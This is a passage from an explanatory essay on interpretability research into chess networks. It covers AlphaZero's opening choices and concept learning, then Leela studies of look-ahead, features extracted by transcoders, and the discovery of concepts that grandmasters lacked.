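In the early records of human games, nearly everyone played 1.e4. Later, 1.d4 caught up and was slightly more popular in the early twentieth century, and then 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 gained ground. AlphaZero's policy stays roughly uniform for about 25,000 training steps, after which 1.e4 and 1.d4 rise together within a short period. The combined probability of the four most popular human replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rises from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

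AlphaZero dropped some of its early choices later in training. After 1.e4 e5, it took up both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4 almost as quickly. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* mentions a parallel in Go, where a system trained by self-play learned joseki, the standard corner sequences of human players, and later abandoned them.

AlphaZero's choices narrow more over whole openings than at the first move. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) estimated the entropy of opening lines and found that the number of playable lines is roughly the square root of the number of legal ones. There are 20 legal first moves, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, but AlphaZero's first-move entropy corresponds to seven or eight moves.

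AlphaZero's final probabilities for first moves are hard to compare with how often humans play them. Its policy learns from searches to which the researchers added random noise. In the first 30 plies (single moves by one player) of each training game, the program also chose its moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited each one. The policy therefore keeps some probability on every first move, including poor ones. McGrath and colleagues warn for similar reasons against reading much into AlphaZero's marked preference for 1.d4 late in training.

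The human data include only 135 games from 1400 to 1800, the earliest from 1475. For the twentieth century, McGrath and colleagues used about 10,000 games per decade, and from 1970 they took the games of the highest-rated players. Some of the widening may therefore come from changes in whose games survive or enter the sample. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since the shift away from 1.e4 is so large.

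A more basic problem is that the human records describe a community, while each AlphaZero run is one learner. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the records mostly contain the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's data include its games as a beginner.

Individual people do seem to narrow their choice of opening moves as they gain experience. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2023) analysed 123 million Lichess games between almost a million players. Beginners varied their first move as White more than experts did. Among people with at least 3,000 games, the variety of first moves and of openings also fell over their careers. However, experts encountered more variety than beginners when the variations within each opening were counted. On the first move, AlphaZero looks more like a person gaining experience than like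 the history of chess, although even beginners on Lichess do not start with random moves as AlphaZero did.

### Four training runs disagree about the Ruy Lopez

Separate runs of AlphaZero each narrow their repertoire in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), but they settle on different moves, so their combined repertoire widens. The same can happen in a community of players. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks White's pawn on e4. For many years players considered the Berlin slightly worse, but Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many people now think the two replies are equally good.

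McGrath and colleagues compared four runs that started from different random seeds. After a million steps, their policies gave these probabilities:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two of the four runs strongly favor 3...Nf6, and the other two strongly favor 3...a6. The averages over all four runs, 49% for 3...Nf6 and 45% for 3...a6, hide this split and wrongly suggest that AlphaZero clearly favors neither move.

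Self-play can presumably turn a small early lead into a preference this large, because the search favours moves to which the policy already gives a higher probability, and the policy then learns from the search. If both moves lead to equally good positions, the evaluations do little to correct the imbalance. A probability of 90% is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero has found the better move. McGrath and colleagues take the disagreement between runs as support for the human view that neither reply is definitely better.

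In one of the runs that chose the Berlin defence, the preference developed quickly after around 100,000 steps, whereas human players took a long time to appreciate it. At 100,000 steps, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, to a tenth of its previous value. This may have helped to settle the preference, but they did not test whether it did.

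### Kramnik saw material first, then king safety

Games between networks from different stages of training give more direct evidence about the order of concepts. The researchers took four networks from a single training run, after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each network play 100 games against the next. Kramnik described the differences in their play before he saw any of the quantitative results.

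The network at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier network had only a crude understanding of material. It misjudged complex positions, entered bad exchanges and lost because it had fewer pieces left.

The network at 64,000 training steps beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety. The earlier network underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and it overestimated its own attacks. He also found the later network somewhat stronger in every respect.

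King safety came up again in the last pairing, which the later network won by 52 games to 8. The journal article reports 20 draws, which leaves 20 games unaccounted for. According to Kramnik, the network at 128,000 steps was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He noticed a smaller difference in positional play and endgames.

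This order agrees with the changing weights in AlphaZero's evaluation. But Kramnik was the only judge, and he co-authored the study. Although he had not seen the quantitative results, McGrath and colleagues do not mention hiding from him which network had trained longer.

McGrath and colleagues point out that human beginners also learn about material early, but their study had no data on how people learn, and many beginners get the piece values from a teacher or a book. A simpler explanation for AlphaZero is that material is one of the best clues to who will win, so a network that has to forecast results gains a lot by learning it first.

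### Did tactical skill come before positional skill?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short sequences of moves that win material or give checkmate, while positional play aims for advantages that may matter only many moves later.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the search could explain this order. If each position has 25 legal moves and the policy gives them equal probability, searching every continuation to a depth of two plies takes 25 + 625 = 650 simulations, most of a budget of 800. If the policy has narrowed the choice to five moves per position, 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 simulations reach a depth of four plies. The real search distributes its simulations less evenly, but it can also look further ahead as the policy concentrates on fewer moves. AlphaZero may therefore be unable to judge slow plans until its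 policy has learned to discard most moves.

To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings, such as the Najdorf Sicilian, and ten positional ones, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined. All of them are supposed to be equal for both sides. The networks played 100 games from each opening at about one second per move, so every row below covers 1,000 games. The percentages are for the later network.

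| Networks | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later network's lead is larger in the tactical openings, but only by 22 Elo points in the first pairing and 29 in the second. In the first pairing, counting draws as half a point, it scored 89.1% in the tactical openings and 87.7% in the others. In the second, it scored 70.6% and 67.0%. If we treat the games as independent, the gap of 1.4 percentage points in the first pairing has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be chance. The 3.6-point gap in the second has a standard error of about 1.4 and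 is harder to attribute to chance. However, games from the same opening are probably not independent, and there were only ten openings of each type.

Draws make the result even harder to interpret because quiet openings produce more of them, which pulls the score toward 50%. Among decisive games, the later network (128,000 steps) won 91% in the positional openings and 81% in the tactical ones, so by this measure its advantage was greater in positional play.

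Even a clear difference in the match results would not settle which skill came first, because the matches measure improvement after 32,000 steps. A network that had already mastered tactics by then should have had less left to gain in tactical openings. McGrath and colleagues call the results circumstantial evidence that tactical skill may come earlier or grow faster, and acknowledge that other explanations are possible, but I would give this evidence almost no weight.

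### Early self-play networks do not play like weaker people

If self-play networks improved the way people do, versions from early in training should make the same moves as weak players, and later versions the same moves as stronger players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this with eight versions of Leela on nine sets of Lichess games, covering ratings from 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each set. The sets leave out the first ten plies of every game, so the results have little to do with memorised openings.

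Leela's accuracy at predicting human moves hardly depended on the players' ratings. One version of intermediate strength matched about 40% of the moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weakest versions did slightly better on the lowest-rated players than on the others, and the strongest version did slightly better on the highest-rated. But the weakest version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list matched at most 26.3% of moves, compared with 46.0% for the strongest, so an early Leela is a poor model of a beginner.

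Maia is a human-imitation model based on Leela's network design. Each version was trained on human games from one rating group and best predicted the moves of players near that group, with a peak accuracy between about 51% and 53%. The versions trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, while the weakest and strongest of the listed Leela versions agreed in only 28%. Weak and strong human players apparently share many habits that a self-play network lacks early in training.

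Matching human moves is a different test from finding human concepts. An early version of Leela could evaluate material about as well as a human beginner and still play moves that no beginner would consider. The result does count against the stronger idea that a partly trained self-play engine resembles a person who is still learning.

### What changes with the random seed and the training settings

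The results of the concept probes are much more consistent between runs than the choice of opening. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run and found the same pattern of development across layers and training steps. They judged this by comparing the plots, without an overall measure of agreement, and two runs are too few to rule out an occasional exception. Still, the contrast with the Ruy Lopez makes sense if the concepts help to forecast results in any run while the choice between two equally good moves does not.

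A few broad stages are probably common to all runs. Piece values come first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and recognisable openings follow between about 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network must know enough about piece values before a sensible opening gives it a tangible advantage. This is plausible, since a slightly better first move hardly matters between players who keep giving away pieces.

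The finer order is less certain. In the preprint, space has a fairly low weight in AlphaZero's evaluation and emerges late in training, but in the journal version it is one of the first two concepts with a significant weight. The two accounts may be compatible, because a weight can be detectable early and still be small. Even so, a concept's place in the order can depend on what counts as having learned it.

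The step numbers depend on the training settings. Training began with a million positions from random games, but the network had used these up before step 250, so they cannot explain why openings appeared only around step 25,000. By then, the program had replaced the game-generating network 25 times. McGrath and colleagues say that replacing it more or less often would change when openings appear. They studied only the settings that had produced the strongest AlphaZero, so it is unknown whether weaker settings would change only the timing or also the order.

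## What have studies of Leela Chess Zero added?

The Leela project publishes its networks, so outside researchers can run interventions on them that they cannot run on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this access to study whether a network computes later moves before choosing its next move. Other researchers have extracted features from chess networks without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for.

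The studies cover five networks. Four learned from self-play games, while MAIA-3 learned from human games but shares its design with Leela-CF.

| Study | Network | Games it learned from | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | T82, 109 million parameters | Self-play, with search results from an earlier Leela | Lichess puzzles |
| Sandmann and colleagues | T82 | The same | Lichess puzzles |
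| Lin and colleagues | BT4 | Self-play | Human games on Lichess |
| *Chessformer* | Leela-CF, 191 million parameters | Self-play games from an earlier Leela run | A few examples of attention |
| *Chessformer* | MAIA-3, 79 million parameters | Human games on Lichess | Human games on Lichess |
| Monroe and Chalmers | CF-240M, 243 million parameters | Self-play games from an earlier Leela run | Two engine games and one human game |

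Most of the positions come from human games because Lichess builds its puzzles from them. Most positions in the AlphaZero study also came from human games. A concept that matters only in positions people rarely reach would therefore be hard to find, even if a self-play network relied on it.

### Does Leela look ahead?

The probe for mate threats in AlphaZero could not distinguish calculation from a learned pattern. Jenner and colleagues examined the question in T82, a 15-layer transformer trained on an earlier Leela's self-play searches. They first trained it a little further to ignore the seven previous positions, so they could alter positions without inventing a history for each. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

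In one of the study's puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If T82 looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until two moves later.

Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 puzzles down to about 22,500. They kept a puzzle if a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10%, T82 gave each of these moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. The results therefore concern difficult puzzles that T82 solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position.

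The experiment required a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which the solution no longer works, for a reason that simple rules of thumb would not reveal. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept those in which T82's probability for the old solution fell below 10% while the tiny network's assessment of that move hardly worsened. It then picked the one that changed the tiny network's output least.

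The researchers then used activation patching, copying activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the early layers, the square where the two positions differ has the largest effect, because the inputs are identical everywhere else. In the late layers, the first move's destination (g6 in the example) has the largest effect, because T82 computes a move's score from its starting square and destination. In the middle layers, the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4) becomes important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle has an average effect of 0.55.

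The opponent's reply has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the network to need to represent it much.

Information about h4 also has to reach g6 to influence the decision. Each layer of T82 has 24 attention heads, and each head has a 64×64 table of weights that set how much information every square takes from every other. When the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight links the destination of the first move to that of the follow-up. The network has about 1.5 million of these weights, and setting this one to zero lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%.

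Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Together these make up more than a fifth of T82's 360 heads. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square. The network could then still represent the rook's arrival on h4 but not what the rook would do from there. Across puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

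T82 was given some of this geometry, since its input lists which squares a piece of some type could reach from each square in one move. CF-240M instead learned a set of vectors for the relation between each pair of squares, and Monroe and Chalmers report that most of its heads also follow the movement of one piece type. These heads keep their pattern even when no piece of that type is left on the board.

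Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the follow-up move. Their probe is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the activations of two squares together instead of taking a weighted sum of one set. It gives each square y a score for being the follow-up's destination:

score(y) = (U h_y)·(V h_f) + c

In this formula, h_y stands for the activations on square y, f is the destination of the first move, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe was right in 92% of held-out puzzles when it used the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so little of the first probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself.

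The interventions provide much stronger evidence of look-ahead than a probe score alone would, but they do not establish that T82 plays through the moves one after another, because a network that had learned many mating patterns might also link g6 with h4. The rook-head result is some evidence against that explanation, since it suggests that T82 uses the same heads that handle rooks generally to work out what the rook does from its future square. But Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm precisely. They also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so it is unknown whether T82 compares alternatives as a search does.

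The mechanism may also be specialised for sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects are generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in head 12 matters less than the head's remaining 4,095 weights combined.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

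T82 may find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues developed a way to read a move from each layer of this network. They set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that produces the policy. The resulting players get stronger with depth. Their Elo is about 1000 after layer 5, stays below 1120 through layer 11, and then rises to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268.

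In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers rank greedy captures highest, layer 9 a check, and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The correct knight sacrifice ranks highest only in the final output. In many other puzzles, the solution appears in an earlier layer and then disappears. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles, and they collected 8,648 of them using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network outputs a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%.

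The middle layers may find some solutions by luck, because training never required them to produce a move and their rankings of the legal moves have almost no correlation with the final ranking. However, 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, just before the network's final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy ranks first.

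Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found similar patterns. The bilinear probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In cases where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end, removing the single weight in head 12 displaced that move from first place 29.9% of the time. So look-ahead contributed to at least some of the solutions that the network later discarded.

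To find out what replaces these solutions, they used Stockfish 8's concepts in a different way from McGrath and colleagues. Instead of fitting probes, they asked how much the moves that a layer favours would change each concept:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m)·[c(s_m) − c(s)]

The sum is over all legal moves m, where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to m, s is the current position, and s_m is the position after m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 40 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If a later layer swaps the probabilities, its preference is 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 20 = +2.

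Early and middle layers of T82 favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats, moving from aggression toward balance until all four concepts have similar values. This shift can't be compared directly with the fading of Stockfish's threats score in AlphaZero's later layers, because a layer can contain information about threats without favouring moves that create them.

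The steering experiment tests whether this shift causes the forgetting. The researchers calculated the average change in activations that would make T82 give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed layer 13's activations in the opposite direction. On 10,000 general puzzles, with the best setting, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. On puzzles not used to choose the strength of the push, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

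The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. These puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so part of the gain must come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in a set full of sacrifices. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that removing this preference simply uncovers solutions that look-ahead had already found.

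When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solution, so the preference does not come from a training objective that rewards the wrong move. The researchers suggest that playing safe is sensible in most self-play games and that the network overgeneralizes from them. If so, self-play produced something like a cautious human style without human examples.

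### Extracting features without a list of concepts

Every method so far starts with something to look for, whether a Stockfish score or the next move in a puzzle. Lin and colleagues instead let a second set of networks divide up the computation of BT4, a larger self-play Leela, and interpreted the parts afterwards. For the feed-forward steps they used transcoders:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)
ŷ = W_D z + b_D

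Here x is the input to the step on one square. The transcoder computes 16,384 feature activations, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then uses those 30 to compute ŷ, a reconstruction of the step's output. Because so few features can be active at once, training encourages each to represent something specific. A sparse autoencoder, which others have used on transcript-trained models, works similarly but reconstructs its own input instead of a step's output.

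A similar method, Lorsa, extracts features from the attention layers and also shows which squares contributed to a feature's activation. Together, the two methods produce about 490,000 features across BT4's 15 layers. The outputs rebuilt from these features capture more than 60% of the variance in every part of the network, so the features may miss much of the computation in the least accurately rebuilt parts.

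Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed its meaning and wrote a rule to test the guess. They list 21 features in seven groups:

- pieces of a certain kind
- the starting square or destination of the predicted move
- the expected result of the game
- captures
- tactics
- spatial relations
- piece movement

Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active.

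| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares of the same colour as the one the player's king is on | 100% | 8.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
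| A rook or queen that the player will lose because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The starting square of the predicted move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The simplest features match human descriptions almost perfectly, but the tactical ones match less closely. The feature for threats of mate by the opponent's queen activates on only a tenth of the squares that satisfy its rule. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to splitting, in which the network distinguishes several cases that the rule groups together. If so, the network does represent the human concept, but spreads it over many narrower features. The rule could also fail to describe what the feature responds to.

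Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, while individual units in BT4's feed-forward steps averaged 2.05. The extracted features were therefore much easier to interpret than the individual units. For complexity, transcoder features averaged only 2.25 and Lorsa features 2.54. Neither rating measures whether a feature corresponds to an established chess concept, because a consistent pattern may have no name.

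Lin and colleagues then tested what some features do. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by moving the queen to h7, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Such misses are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. Black's rook doesn't defend h7, so a feature for the rook's defensive coverage is inactive there. When the researchers copied the feature's activation onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

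More strangely, switching off the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues trace the error to the network overestimating how much it needs to defend. This resembles the preference for safety in T82, but the evidence comes from a single position and their account of the intermediate steps is complicated.

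They also found a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4, the same moves as in the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and later features carry this information back to g6. This extends the evidence for look-ahead to another self-play network. Across many positions, the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two preferred moves overlap by only 7% on average, so BT4 seems to process its candidate moves largely separately. This would help it compare them, but the small overlap doesn't show that it searches through their consequences.

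*Chessformer* reports features for forks and pins in MAIA-3, the human-imitation model, not in Leela. MAIA-3 receives the players' ratings as well as the board. The transcoder covered two of its eight layers and produced 8,192 features. The annotated examples include an opposing knight pinned by a bishop, a king in danger of mate on the back rank, and a square from which a piece could block a passed or advancing pawn. Others have a clear description but no common name, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner.

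*Chessformer* shows only attention patterns for Leela-CF, the self-play network with the same design. In one head, the part of the attention that depends on board geometry covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement late. This fits the standard advice to activate the king in the endgame, but one head is too little evidence that Leela-CF represents the idea.

### Fortresses and trapped pieces

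Monroe and Chalmers argue that CF-240M understands some positions more like a human than conventional engines do. One of their examples is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break despite its advantage. In a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, CF-240M assigns a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing move and 76.3% to a draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and evaluated this one as +7 in its own favor. Even +3 normally means an almost certain win, and Stockfish's evaluation stayed above that for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn.

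In another game, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. CF-240M gives the advance a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, and puts Black's chance of winning at 40.3%. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn from b2, which lets the rook escape. The probability of the advance fell to 4.8% and Black's chance of winning to 17.1%. A network that relied on counting material would have raised Black's chance of winning, because White had lost a pawn.

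The comparison with the missing pawn makes the trapped rook a more convincing example than the fortress, for which Monroe and Chalmers give no such test. But both examples rely on the network's outputs, so they don't show whether any feature inside CF-240M represents a fortress or a trapped piece. Monroe and Chalmers also chose positions in which the network did well. To show that it detects fortresses reliably, they would need a larger set that includes positions that only look like fortresses.

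The third example is a game in which the British grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up the board to help attack Jan Timman's. CF-240M picks Short's move at every turn. The agreement is notable because the model had no human games to memorise, but choosing correctly at each turn does not show that it planned the whole walk from the start.

### What share of the features has a human name?

None of these papers measures what share of a self-play network's features people can interpret. Lin and colleagues tested 21 of roughly 490,000 features, and chose those 21 because they could interpret them. They say some features remain difficult to interpret, but not how many.

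The nearest estimate comes from MAIA-3. *Chessformer* describes features in numbered order, which avoids selecting the clearest ones within a layer. Of the 38 features with a written description, it marks six as not interpretable and one as not fully interpretable. The other 31 make up 82%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 91%. The true share for the whole network is probably lower, because the features come from two layers that the researchers chose partly for how interpretable they looked.

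Only about ten of the 31 descriptions refer to established chess ideas, such as a pin, a weak square, a centralised piece or a blockade, though another reader might count differently. None of the 38 mentions a fork, although *Chessformer* reports fork features elsewhere among the 8,192. Most features can therefore be interpretable even if only a minority match the vocabulary of chess books.

The percentage of features with a human name also depends on how the features are extracted. If a researcher allows more features, "pin" may split into a dozen of them, which raises the percentage even though the network is the same. Weighting each feature by its effect on the chosen move would partly correct for this, because many features with little effect would no longer outweigh one with a large effect.

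*Chessformer* presents two networks suited to a comparison, Leela-CF and MAIA-3, which share a design but learned from different kinds of games. Researchers could extract features from both and have players judge random samples without knowing which network each came from. A large difference in the judgments would suggest that the training games matter, but not conclusively, because Leela-CF is also more than twice as large, has 15 layers instead of eight, and learned to match a search rather than the moves of people with a given rating.

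## What did AlphaZero know that grandmasters did not?

Some features inside Leela have no human name, but they aren't necessarily new chess knowledge, since they could be useless or already familiar to strong players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that lead to better moves, that people lack, and that people can learn. Four grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. Together, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards.

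Schut and colleagues divide knowledge of a game into what people and the machine share, what only people have, and what only the machine has. The best-known example of machine-only knowledge comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Press and Golubev (2026) recount in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000.

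### Finding a concept without labels

Training a probe requires labelled positions, and people can't label positions for a concept they don't know. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels. From a given position, MCTS produces a preferred line of play and other lines with a lower value or fewer visits. The researchers assume that some concept usually explains the preference and is therefore more present along the preferred line than along a rejected one.

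They took the starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, keeping those in which the policies of two versions ranked different moves first. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one had an expected score of about 61%. The difference between two such similar players is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each concept, the researchers solved this problem:

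minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

z_t⁺ stands for the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, z_t⁻ for the activations after t moves of a rejected line, and T for the length of the lines. The concept vector v has one weight for each activation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. v is the sparsest direction along which every position in the preferred line scores at least as high as its counterpart in the rejected line. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so solving the problem requires a positive margin.

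Suppose a layer has only two activations and the margin is 1. After one move, the first activation is higher in the preferred line by 1 and the second by 2. After two moves, the first is again higher by 1, but the second is lower by 2. The solution is v = (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the activation that is consistently higher. Any weight on the second activation would help at one of these points and hurt at the other.

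A real layer has up to 16,384 activations, so many directions can separate one pair of lines, some of them by accident. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on. Each branch adds inequalities that the direction must satisfy. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those may be arbitrary. If a plan works by preventing something, they reversed the inequality, because the concept should be less present in the preferred line.

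A concept vector v assigns a number, v·z, to any position, so it still defines a concept in the sense of the earlier studies, but no one has written a rule for it. The method can find only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express, and it looks for a single concept behind each plan, even though a plan may well have several.

The inequalities also don't show that AlphaZero preferred a line because of the concept. Press and Golubev give an example of how such a contrast can mislead. They asked language models for rules that are true of positions after a good move and false after a weaker one. One proposed rule was that Black has a pawn on d6. This rule distinguished the positions, but it was still true after White later wasted the advantage, so it does little to explain why White was better.

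### AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than human games

To choose which layers to search for concept vectors, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, so two activations that are always equal count as one dimension.

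| Layer | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, the end of the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23, in the part that produces the policy | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The analysis used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so the sample size did not limit the ranks. The rank for AlphaZero's games is 412 higher at layer 19 and 227 higher at layer 23, the two layers where the researchers looked for concepts. They informally describe rank as a proxy for the number of concepts. They think it unlikely that AlphaZero's games have higher ranks simply because their positions are more varied, since the ranks are nearly equal at the input.

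That last argument is weaker than it looks. There are 736 ways to place one piece on one square, excluding pawns on the first and last rows. The input ranks of 730 and 728 are close to this number, so both sets of games may just contain nearly every such placement. We could then infer little from the input rank about which combinations of pieces occur, and strategic ideas depend on combinations.

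The difference of 412 at layer 19 is not a count of new concepts either, because rank counts a direction in which the activations barely vary the same as one in which they vary a lot. The ranks also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. Since 7,857 and 8,269 add up to less than 16,384, the overlap could be anything from none to all of the smaller set, and human games could have directions that AlphaZero's games lack. The comparison was a reasonable way to choose layers, but it is not much evidence of superhuman knowledge.

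### Can an earlier AlphaZero learn the concept?

Many candidate vectors fit only the position they came from. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. They first collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. For the student, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in less than 20% of the test prototypes. The student had therefore learned chess but apparently not the concept.

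The student trained on some of the prototypes by reducing this loss:

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies give every move the same probability, and it grows as they differ. The sum is over the training prototypes x. The researchers then measured how often student and teacher chose the same move in prototypes the student had not seen, where memorised solutions would not help. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

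The published examples use a student from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it matched the teacher on the concept being taught about as often as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Both groups learned from the same teacher, so a better teacher alone cannot explain the gains.

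However, students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students that trained on random positions, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may just be more instructive, perhaps because they show a clearer difference between a good plan and a bad one. Teaching one concept and testing the student on another would help to separate this general benefit from learning of the concept itself.

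### The novelty score

A concept that an early AlphaZero lacks can still be familiar to people. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each remaining vector with the directions found in human games and in AlphaZero's games. They used singular value decomposition, which turns a set of activations into a list of perpendicular directions. If u_i^h are the directions from human games and u_i^a those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score of v is

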